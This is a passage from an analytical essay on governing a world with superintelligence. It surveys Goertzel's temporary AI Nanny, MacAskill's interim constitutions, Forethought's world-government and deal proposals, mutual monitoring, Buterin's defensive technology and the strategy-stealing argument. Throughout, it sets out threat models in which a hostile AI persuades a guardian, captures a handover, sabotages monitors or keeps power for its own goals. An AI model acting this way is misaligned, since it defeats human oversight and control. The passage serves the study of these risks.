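In theory, this prevents both hostile subversion and permanent lock-in. The Nanny resists changes to its goals, which keeps intruders out, and the deadline limits how long its errors can last. If it enforced the over-broad virus ban, children would keep dying for up to two centuries, which would be dreadful but not permanent.

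Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny has five premises. Nobody can practically halt the exponential advance of technology. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and intelligence. People also become less able to monitor what everyone is developing and to prevent disasters. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than anything with a predictably high chance of bringing about a good "Singularity", his word for the transformation that superhuman AI would bring. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. He thought the first four were likely but not certain, and he called the last a value judgement. Only the last premise makes the Nanny temporary, since the other four would support a permanent one just as well.

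Goertzel said that the figure of 200 years was arbitrary, but he seems to have meant it as a fixed term. When asked what would happen if people learned to build a Friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, he accepted that they would have to wait another 180. He recommended patience, since a working Nanny would keep everyone alive and fairly happy in the meantime.

### An open mind as a way in

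The Nanny might misread one of its goals, for example by deciding that "threatening technology" includes the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver genes. Nobody could change the goal, because the Nanny would resist, so the doctors could only tell it that it had misunderstood. Goertzel included the duty to be open-minded for this reason.

He admitted that this remedy could fail in the same way as the goals it is supposed to fix. The Nanny might misinterpret the openness goal too, and keep applying its wrong reading of the others without reconsidering it. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and said that people should get a feel for how a Nanny behaves before giving it too much power. He answered only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

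Commenting on Althaus's post, jimrandomh warned of the opposite danger. Suggestions that move the Nanny from a wrong reading to a right one are very hard to distinguish from those that do the reverse, so an open mind is "a destabilizing factor and a security hole". The doctors cannot correct a Nanny that is too sure of its reading, but the man who wants a plague can persuade one that is not sure enough.

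The Nanny's intelligence would help it resist a human who tried to persuade it. Goertzel compared the Nanny to a friendly, clever person supervising a room full of chimps, and such a person would see through most of the chimps' plans. But a hostile superintelligence could write an argument and let an intelligent, thoughtful human present it in complete sincerity.

As one repair, jimrandomh suggested that the Nanny take suggestions only from a trustworthy set of exceptionally good thinkers, provided that they could keep their sanity and values as they grew extremely old. This would be safer than listening to everyone, but an enemy could try to capture the few people the Nanny listens to. The inhibition against unpopular actions is no more reliable, since whether people object to a plan depends heavily on how it is presented, and the Nanny could be the one presenting it.

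The plan is most vulnerable to hostile subversion at the handover. Goertzel's list requires only that the successor be more intelligent than the Nanny, so a hostile superintelligence would qualify. It would not have to deceive the Nanny or break into it, because the Nanny would have a duty to hand over control of the world when the time came.

Goertzel presumably expected people to spend the 200 years preparing a good successor. But jimrandomh pointed out that the Nanny is also supposed to prevent threatening technologies, which include more intelligent AI. People could not prepare a successor without research and prototypes. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that the Nanny should probably prevent only unauthorized or unsupervised work. That is sensible, but whoever authorizes the work then has a large say in who rules next.

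### Whether a Nanny is easier to build

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter in the same discussion, thought that an AI Nanny would be even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because the usual problems apply about as strongly and the Nanny must also carry out a specific wish. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, cites their paper in its entry on the subject.

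Goertzel had already heard a version of this and called it "wholly implausible". A Friendly AI has to keep its goals while rewriting itself to become massively more intelligent, which he thought raised hard philosophical and engineering problems. A Nanny avoids these problems by staying roughly as it is. He thought people could build a Nanny in a couple of decades if they really tried.

That is a good reply about keeping goals, but the Nanny also needs the right goals to begin with. The commenter MinibearRex argued that anyone who could program those goals into a smarter-than-human machine must already know how to state all of human morality. This is probably too strong, because a temporary guardian doesn't need all of morality. Its understanding of art, marriage and the good life can be crude if it stops plagues and then gives up control.

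The duty to hand over control is one of the Nanny's goals, so the deadline limits the harm from other mistakes only if the programmers specify that duty correctly. If they cannot make the Nanny understand "a result that most people would oppose", they cannot count on it to understand "hand over control". In the 199th year it might judge that no candidate was really more intelligent, or it might hand over to an heir that it had designed to follow its instructions exactly.

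Keeping an AI's mind fixed doesn't guarantee that its values will stay the same. jimrandomh noted that they can drift as the world changes and the definitions the AI uses to understand it change too. For example, Goertzel hoped one day to make many copies of himself and merge some of them with powerful AIs. If people began to do this under the Nanny, it would have to decide whether ten thousand copies of one person counted towards a strong majority of humans.

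jimrandomh concluded that capping an AI's intelligence is a good safeguard for a shorter period, while people develop and test it. Capping it and then giving it full control of the world leaves most of the difficulty and danger in place. This seems right as engineering, and it also suggests a pause in which people, rather than an AI, hold power for a limited time and AI advises them.

Goertzel's plan still involves human institutions, because somebody has to build the Nanny. He considered the fear that its developers would add a secret override that made it obey only them. His first answer was that they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected an override would probably capture and torture them for the password. Honest developers would face the same danger if people suspected them. His better answer was to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process.

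### Locking in a little to keep the rest open

The philosopher William MacAskill has developed a version in which people govern during the interim, with AI advising them. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people can debate what a good society would be. He thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible.

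Such a period would not come about by itself. If everyone is free to compete, the cultures with the strongest armies, the fastest growth or the most children will dominate, and none of these advantages makes a culture's values better. Somebody has to place lasting restraints on the competition. MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox", because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. His examples included protection for free speech and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. In the virus case, it should be easy to change the exact wording of the ban, but not the rule that nobody may use a plague to settle a disagreement.

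In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued that MacAskill had overlooked a danger in his own remedy. Central powers strong enough to run a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might themselves impose one set of values on everyone. Competition may also make values converge eventually, but Hanson guessed that a central regulator would make this happen much faster. He also doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values in the past. A hostile reviewer for AIER, a free-market institute, saw a related problem. MacAskill wanted to delay events that risk lock-in, including the formation of a world government, but a world government was the only thing the reviewer could think of that could delay technology everywhere.

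MacAskill hoped that a credible promise to rule out lock-in would remove the pressure to lock in one's own values first, but the proposal also raises a question of consent. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objected that MacAskill and his movement presumed to legislate for humanity without authority from the living or the unborn. He expected resistance from the many people whose values MacAskill would consider closed-minded. A devout community that believes it already knows how to live has little use for centuries of moral exploration, and may see the arrangement as a slow attack on its faith.

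### One month at a time

MacAskill's later proposals are easier to defend against these critics because they assume little at the outset. He now writes for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His aim is "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* compares aiming for viatopia to being a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

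Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* explains how a society might reach viatopia in short steps. As AI progress becomes explosive, the leading country could pause frontier development for one month. It could plausibly do this alone and still keep its lead. Its leaders may then decide they need another month, and after that a few more. Each time, they would decide with the latest facts and better AI advice than anyone has today.

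A constitution could develop in the same way. Once somebody has built aligned human-level AI, the leading country would invite every other country to a convention, which would have one month to write rules on matters such as the ownership of space and the rights of AIs. If a month is too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution that lasts a year and then renegotiate it. The whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people choose to do all the thinking themselves.

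In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) adds a trigger for the convention. Technical benchmarks would define a threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had crossed it. The United States would then have to pause frontier development for a month and convene the other countries. The threshold should come before the risk of catastrophe becomes serious, but late enough for AI to help with the deliberation.

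Goertzel had to choose the length of the interim before anybody knew how hard the problems were. MacAskill leaves that choice to people who will know more, which is clearly better. But a pause renewed monthly needs twelve renewals in its first year, and an enemy could try to influence each one.

Much also depends on what happens if the members of an interim government cannot agree. Suppose nine members govern under a temporary constitution that lapses unless seven of them renew it. Any three can then end it, so a rogue who would prefer no rules has to capture only three. If the constitution instead remains in force until seven members agree on a replacement, any three can keep it for ever.

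Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that every major new law or institution lapse unless it is reauthorized after a set period, such as 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill adds that the period could be measured in computation instead of years. If AI systems did a century's thinking every year, a law with a 20-year term would bind them for 2,000 years' worth of thinking.

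### An interim world government

An interim order might also arise without a convention. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government. The project has to decide whose orders, or which constitution, the AGI follows, and the most obvious arrangement gives its own governing board the final say. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm every other country without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. The board could still choose to give power away, but nobody else would have a say. This scenario depends on very fast, sustained progress concentrated in one project, and nobody knows whether that will happen.

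The note recommends preparing for the possibility by putting several governments in charge of the project under an explicitly interim agreement. The agreement would set up a governing structure for a fixed number of years and require the members to renegotiate it afterwards. The note recommends an interim arrangement because a good world government is very hard to design, and people will do it much better after more thought and with help from AGI and superintelligence.

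Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population extremely fast, either with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. Under one person, one vote, whichever country grew fastest could take over. Larger countries would have larger shares. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would probably refuse to join.

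These two rules conflict over time, as the note acknowledges. Suppose that a country of 100 million people has 100 votes and a country of 10 million has 10, or one vote per million people in each. If the small country then creates a billion digital citizens, each of its citizens will have about a hundredth of a neighbour's voting power. They may regard this as an outrage, while the neighbours may reply that nobody should gain power by copying software. Fixed votes are safer in an interim government than in a permanent one, because a renegotiation after a few years could adjust the shares before the gap became enormous.

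The note would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy to be feasible. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. It argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion increases it only about tenfold.

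The billions of people outside the project will not find that argument convincing. They might steal the AI's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres. The note therefore says that outsiders should receive major benefits and credible reassurance that the project will not violate their sovereignty. A fixed term could help reassure them, but only if they believe it will be honoured. The note still leans against giving authoritarian countries much formal power.

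The project would also need to be able to slow down when necessary, so Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. Even pauses of a few months each could be very valuable. But the monopoly that would make them possible is also the most dangerous thing to grant a government that is supposed to give up power.

### Deals that cannot wait

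Waiting also has disadvantages. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for making binding agreements early, because some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Similarly, people can insure a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

In the main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). If they agree to split the resources equally, each gets 5,000 units, which is fifty times what the gamble is worth.

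As one side pulls ahead, it has less reason to share. If its chance of winning is *p*, it values the gamble at 10,000 to the power *p* units, so it will accept an equal split of 5,000 only while *p* is below about 92 per cent. At 95 per cent, the leader would want at least 6,300 units, and the other side would accept anything over 1.6. They could still make a deal, but a very unequal one. A long reflection that began only after the race was over would come too late to help the loser.

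The example depends on both sides being cautious. A government that valued every unit equally would put the gamble at 5,000.5 units and reject the equal split. Fanatics who want the whole universe to follow their creed may reason this way, and they are the people everybody else would most like to bind.

The paper also considers deals between individuals. Someone less worried about risk could insure a more cautious person's future wealth. Two people could agree to move resources between them if later research settled a moral question, with an AI as the judge. But people might sign away a fortune before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. The paper therefore suggests tests of understanding, a cap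 on how much anybody can stake (perhaps 10 per cent of their claim on future resources), and a procedure for cancelling deals that were foolish given what the parties knew at the time.

For great powers, the harder problem is enforcement. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken their agreements once they could. The paper's answers include growing in step so that neither side can win by a single betrayal, building AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the country that built them, and creating a joint military under AI control. The author is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

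A time limit would lower the stakes of a bad deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctic resources would be worth, and the review may have made them willing to sign. But a time limit can destroy a deal about power. If the United States and China agree to share resources for 20 years, whoever is stronger in the twentieth year can demand better terms. Both know this from the start, so they may race to become stronger, and the agreement may collapse long before it expires. A power-sharing deal therefore has to outlast the race, and its enforcer has to be as hard to change as a permanent guardian, though it would enforce only that deal.

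### Whether temporary power ends

Rulers can turn a short hold on power into a long one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders could pass the point of no return well before anyone had the technology to hold power forever.

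As with a guardian's risk of subversion, a regime's long-term survival depends greatly on whether its risk of losing power stays constant or falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every term, the chance of surviving 20 terms is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12 per cent. With 10-year terms, the regime will probably lose power within a century. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves every term, the chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81 per cent. Even if the risk started at 50 per cent and halved in the same way, the regime would have a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

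For a regime to have any chance of lasting forever, its risk of falling in each term has to shrink fast enough. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first term, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the regime would eventually fall. That might be no comfort, because it would still have nearly a one-in-four chance of surviving a million terms.

When the risk halves each term, more than half of the total danger to the regime comes in its first term, and almost nine-tenths in its first three. People who want an interim government to leave should therefore set the first deadline early, before the government becomes entrenched. This favours MacAskill's one-year constitution over Goertzel's 200-year Nanny. But short terms mean more handovers. If an enemy had a 1 per cent chance of capturing each renewal, a constitution renewed every year would have only a 13 per cent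 chance of lasting 200 years without being captured.

Even well-meaning leaders could make temporary power permanent. During an explosion of new technology, a responsible government might build a worldwide surveillance system to catch people making plagues, and the same system would catch people organising an opposition. MacAskill adds that leaders could come to see giving up power as morally reckless, since the next government might be fascist. His own plan to extend a pause month by month, which he presents as the positive version of this process, would look much the same from the outside as a regime extending its rule. The difference is whether the people who approve each extension can still refuse.

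It might be easier for a machine to give up power. Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel thought that power corrupts people but need not corrupt an AI. Critics raised AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that any AI system would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have none. But an AI without rivals can still have a reason to keep power. The Nanny is meant to end disease, and it can do far more about disease while it controls the world. Goertzel himself suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years if nobody knew how to build a good successor after the first 200.

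Richard Kennaway, a commenter under Althaus's post, thought that politics was full of temporary measures whose time to end never came. He gave the example of Britain's income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced in 1842 after opposing it before the previous year's election. It was supposed to be temporary. It still expires every year, and every year Parliament renews it. The tax has lasted because successive parliaments wanted the money, and any of them could have let it go. An earlier income tax, which helped to pay for the wars against Napoleon, did end, because Parliament voted in 1816 not to continue it. An expiry date forces a decision, but it does not settle which way the decision will go. (National constitutions and emergency powers supply many more cases of both kinds.)

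Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an interim arrangement that ended as planned. Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. Its allies accepted these terms because it promised to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company. COMSAT's role did not fully end until 1979.

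The United States gave up its majority without a fight, but it had much less to lose than a government with the only superintelligence. The United States wanted to win friends during the Cold War, and a global network needed ground stations in other countries. A project with a decisive advantage might need nothing from anyone, and its board could cancel the talks. The members could try to prevent this in advance by building the AI to stop obeying the interim board on the agreed date, even if the board ordered otherwise. This would work only if nobody, including the board, could change that instruction.

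## Many independent powers instead of one

An interim government, like a permanent guardian, is a single body in charge of the world that must somehow be restrained. Some writers would rather never create such a body. If many states, companies and AI systems share power, an enemy who captures one of them does not control the rest, and a founder's mistake binds only the people who live under it. If nine independent powers have all adopted the over-broad virus ban, one of them can narrow it while the other eight watch whether the change does harm.

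### Hanson on rulers and competition

Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Overcoming Bias, complained that MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but groups compete for so long in a stable environment that the values best suited to winning become the most common. A ruler could freeze any values, including a passing whim of its founders, while competition keeps testing values against alternatives, though only for their ability to spread.

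Hanson thinks the takeover is less likely than MacAskill does. An AI that never dies need not rule anybody or keep its values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software decays even though anyone can copy it for ever. The error-corrected copies described in *AGI and Lock-in* are a fair answer to the point about values, since nobody has ever run a city that way. But they don't help an organisation win control in the first place. Hanson argues that to win control, one AI would have to leap far ahead of everyone else very quickly, and he has long doubted that this will happen.

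*Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, credits larger governments with common standards, more trade and less war. But a government without outside competitors is freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, and its politicians can spend more time fighting over the spoils. A world government is also a single point of failure, so one tyranny could cover the planet.

Hanson adds the worry that a world government might rot. Large software systems get more tangled with every change, until programmers throw them away and start again. Legal codes become harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. But whole biospheres and competitive industries keep improving, even though the organisms and firms inside them decay. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay or keep improving, and wonders whether a very simple, modular one might avoid rot.

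A government that rots eventually falls, which could end lock-in. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries about one that doesn't rot. He has long promoted "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, a world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might block every rival while the population dwindled comfortably towards extinction. Competence would also make a superintelligent guardian with the wrong goal more dangerous.

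### Watchers who watch one another

Even without a world government, people would still need protection from a superintelligence. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a way for many powers to protect themselves. They regard civilisation as already superintelligent, because it solves problems that no individual could, and as fairly safe, because it has no overall goal that could be the wrong one. It is a network of people and institutions who mostly make deals that each side expects to benefit from. The paper proposes adding many AGIs to this network, working for different owners, with none able to dominate.

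One argument against designing a single guardian is that anyone who can control the first AGI well enough to give it good goals should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread the technology among many parties instead. They would then not have to settle what humanity wants. But keeping a divided world safe is harder in one respect, because it has to cope with every AI that anybody builds, including those with careless owners, whereas a guardian's designers need only one AI to behave well.

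The plan therefore needs monitoring. Peterson and her co-authors reject ordinary mass surveillance, which tends to lead to abuse. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to humans until it detects a danger sign everyone agreed on in advance. In the virus case, a monitor inside each gene-synthesis machine might report nothing about the doctors' work and raise the alarm only if it detected the genes of a plague. The monitors would also watch one another, and if one malfunctioned, the others would physically act against it. Everyone could inspect the design, and all the parties would switch it on at the same time, so nobody would have to trust a particular government.

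William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a surveillance programme of this kind called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The government cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system without the protections. It would be harder for one party to remove such protections from jointly controlled monitors, because the other parties could object.

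The whole scheme depends on secure computing, because an enemy who could hack the monitors would control them. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. It is hard to get anybody to use them, since the industry rarely adopts a security mechanism that costs even 3 per cent more.

The paper also acknowledges a problem it cannot solve. Engineers will probably be able to design advanced weapons and defences on computers well before anybody can build them. As the time when they can be built approaches, each side will know that whoever builds first could attack before the shared defence exists. Even if nobody wants a war, each side may strike because it fears the other will, which the paper calls a "Hobbesian Trap".

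Their model for dividing power among people is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design the best possible government. They gave the branches of government the power to check one another and accepted that this would cause some gridlock. Gridlock obstructs the doctors as well as the man who wants a plague, but in a divided world, gridlock in one country obstructs them only there.

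### Armour for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, relies less on watching people and more on making their attacks fail. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit will not automatically select the better kinds. He made a fuller case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030.

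Buterin objected that in this scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people as soon as they were infected by a factor of 3, and even crude improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. Each patient with a disease about as contagious as measles would then infect fewer than one other person instead of 15, and the disease would die out.

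He calls this approach "armor the sheep", rather than hunting down all the wolves. A filter protects people no matter who made the germ, whereas a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack. The armor doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a strong position may not risk that position on an attack that will probably fail in part.

Buterin attaches three conditions. The attacker must not control everyone in charge of local security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on choices that governments make over the next few years, but he is hopeful about the other two. He expects software developers with good AI to find their own bugs before release. He would counter persuasion by giving each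 important decision-maker a loyal AI to examine what a slightly cleverer AI was telling them.

The first condition seems the most fragile. An AI that designs everybody's filters, sensors and bug-finders could make them fail when it chooses, and so could several AIs that have secretly agreed to cooperate. Buterin's argument requires the world's second-strongest AI to be on the defenders' side and not far behind the strongest, and he accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

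In his latest essays, from late 2026, Buterin opposes a plan to create such a lead. Under "Plan C", which he discusses in a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks this could make even the safety-minded laboratories mistrust one another. He wants wider access to models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) are public, and he suggests splitting the weights of other models, presumably so that no holder could run them alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists cryptographic checks and international oversight among his suggestions.

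Releasing model weights publicly would help defenders keep up, but it would also give more capable AI help to anyone who wants to cause a plague. It makes people safer only if defenders gain more from the weights than attackers do, for instance because buildings already have air filters that remove pathogens.

### Copying the enemy's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), which builds on an argument by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a general reason why many friendly powers should be able to keep their share of influence. Suppose friendly groups control 90 per cent of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 10. The friendly side can divide into nine groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence, the nine groups and the AI should all do equally well on average, and the friendly side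 should end up with 90 per cent of the influence over the future.

The argument requires that for any strategy the AI could use, a similar-sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain as much "flexible influence". The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and must be able to decide later. Wei Dai commented that this requirement was less an assumption than a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, though he agreed that the goal would benefit from a better name.

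He also lists ways it could fail. The most basic is that people may not learn to align AI. The hostile AI can use all its intelligence to pursue its own aims, and people cannot do the same if their own AIs don't share their aims.

Human beings are also fragile. A hostile AI can threaten to release a plague, which would not work as a threat against a machine. People can also be talked out of their values, and their values may drift over the centuries while the AI's stay fixed.

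Most people also care about things besides power over the distant future, such as eating well, bringing up children and enjoying themselves, while the AI can invest everything it has. Christiano thinks this gives the AI only a one-time advantage, because people acting on the preferences they do have about the future can compete on equal terms. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer. In the same discussion, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", a danger he thought probably belonged on his list.

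Wei Dai thought many of these failures had a common cause. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and a hostile AI can exploit them. The user may not even be able to understand the strategy their AI needs to copy. Christiano replied that he meant the wishes people would have on reflection, such as a wish to gain influence they could use later to get what they want. That makes the friendly AIs more competitive, but it means they will sometimes act on wishes their users have never had. A commenter, riceissa, pointed out that the actual users might well be unhappy about this.

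### The price of defence

The strategy-stealing argument works best when the contest is over a fixed total, so that one side's loss is another's gain. War is different because it destroys things, and how much depends on the technology.

Suppose the friendly coalition has 90 units of resources and the hostile AI has 10. If attack and defence take equal resources, one unit of attack destroys one unit of defended assets. The AI can use everything it has to destroy 10 units, but that leaves the coalition with 80 and the AI with nothing, so the AI has no good reason to attack.

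Now suppose that one unit of attack destroys twenty units of defended assets. The AI can wipe out all 90 of the coalition's units by spending 4.5 and have 5.5 left, even though the coalition began with nine times its wealth. In general, if one unit of attack destroys *r* units, an aggressor can destroy everyone else once it holds at least 1/(1 + *r*) of all resources. That share is half when *r* is 1, but less than 5 per cent when *r* is 20.

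The coalition could use the same technology. Half a unit of attack would destroy everything the AI has, so whoever strikes first wins, and both sides are in the trap that Peterson and her co-authors describe. If the nine friendly groups each tried to strike first, as the AI does, one of them would probably succeed. That group would then own 5.5 units in a ruined world that used to have 100. A hidden reserve might deter the AI instead, since even half a unit surviving the attack would be more than enough to destroy what the AI had left. But the coalition would have to find the AI before it could retaliate, and an AI with copies in a hundred secret places might not be deterred.

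This view therefore depends more on cheap defence than on a large majority. Buterin's filters and lamps are meant to lower *r*, and each improvement raises the share of the world an aggressor needs.

The shares themselves can also change quickly, as Buterin discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. If every power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. For example, if two powers start with equal resources and double them every year, but one starts six months earlier, that one will always be about 1.4 times as rich. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After about 23 months and a week, the leader has doubled five times and its rival has not quite doubled twice. The leader is then more than eight times as rich, and the ratio is still growing.

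Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, would prevent this by keeping everyone, including the AI, about equally intelligent. Before each improvement to itself, the AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach. Cortese concedes that software is much easier to modify than a brain, and that changing a brain too fast might break the continuity between a person's past and future self. Because the AI would have to wait for humans at every step, any rival whose AI didn't wait would pull ahead.

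### One aggressor among many

Yudkowsky reasonably expected an aggressor to appear eventually among many superintelligences. If each of 100 powers has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming an aggressor, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

The usual reply is that one bad power doesn't matter if the others can stop it. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that most humans are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor in the same way. If the risks are independent, it is almost impossible for more than half of the 100 powers to turn bad together. But the risks may not be independent, because if most of the powers run copies of the same few AI models, a flaw in one model could turn thirty of them bad at once.

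The good powers also have to act together. Suppose nine of them have 10 units each, an aggressor has 10, and a unit of attack cancels a unit of defence. Any one of the nine would use up all its units fighting the aggressor alone. If all nine share the fighting equally, each loses about 1.1 units. But each would prefer to leave the fighting to the other eight, and the aggressor will offer each of them a separate peace. To be reliable, the coalition needs an agreement made in advance, a way to verify an attack, and a penalty for members who don't fight.

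Peterson and her co-authors say that their system, once in place, would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", which would make it look much like a government. A coalition that can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including threats from its members, is probably a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it is democratic.

A looser coalition might avoid permanent lock-in. If nine equal powers join forces only against whoever attacks, they can defeat one aggressor, or perhaps four, but not five. The same limit lets a large group of reformers leave or change the rules without permission. However, a coalition that can defeat four aggressors could also crush four reformers if it mistook them for aggressors or a superintelligence persuaded it to attack them.

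A divided world would come under most pressure to act as one over rules like the virus ban. A plague that starts in the country with the loosest rules can kill people in the other eight, so they have a strong reason to impose their own ban on the ninth. Children would then have nowhere to go for treatment. But if every building has good filters and people can quickly update their immunity, the eight can let their neighbour keep its own rules. Cheaper defences therefore reduce the number of rules that every country has to share.

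Even Buterin has proposed a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial computer hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). Nearly every major power would have to agree to the pause, and there would have to be some way to deal with those that didn't.

### The race for space

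Many independent powers could also lock in a future that none of them chose, through Hanson's second process and without a war or a ruler. Suppose one group's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, and another's grows by 9 per cent because its members spend more time debating how to live. After a century the first group has about two and a half times as much as the second. After a thousand years it has more than 9,000 times as much, and the second group's values have little influence.

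Distant space makes this worse, because whoever leaves first may arrive first. If rival groups expect each other to set out, each has a reason to leave before deciding what to do on arrival, and nobody can call them back.

Peterson and her co-authors suggest dividing the claims in advance on an "Inheritance Day", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, when everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. They propose it mainly because human labour may be worth little once AGI exists, and people will need another source of income. Most of each share would stay in trust at first, since nobody has experience managing such wealth. The plan would also remove much of the reason to race, because settlers could no longer acquire land just by reaching it first. But the powers would have to agree before the first ships left, and the owners would need protection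 from anyone who set out anyway.

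## Refusing to build or empower a superintelligence

Guardians, interim governments and coalitions all have to withstand a superintelligence, and some people think none of them could. They conclude that nobody should build one, which would make premise 2 of the dilemma false. The keyholders of the virus ban would still face bribes, lies and clever reports, but only from other humans and weaker machines. A milder version of this view is that people may build a superintelligence as long as they never give it governing power.

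### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that governments should close the "gates" to AGI, and especially to superintelligence, by banning them. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he thinks the danger lies in systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. A program may play Go better than any human but do nothing else, and a chatbot that discusses everything may still need a person to act on its answers. A system with all three properties could replace people outright.

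He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very powerful as long as it avoids that combination. In the virus case, a tool could design the harmless virus that carries a gene into a child's cells, and doctors and keyholders would decide whether to allow it.

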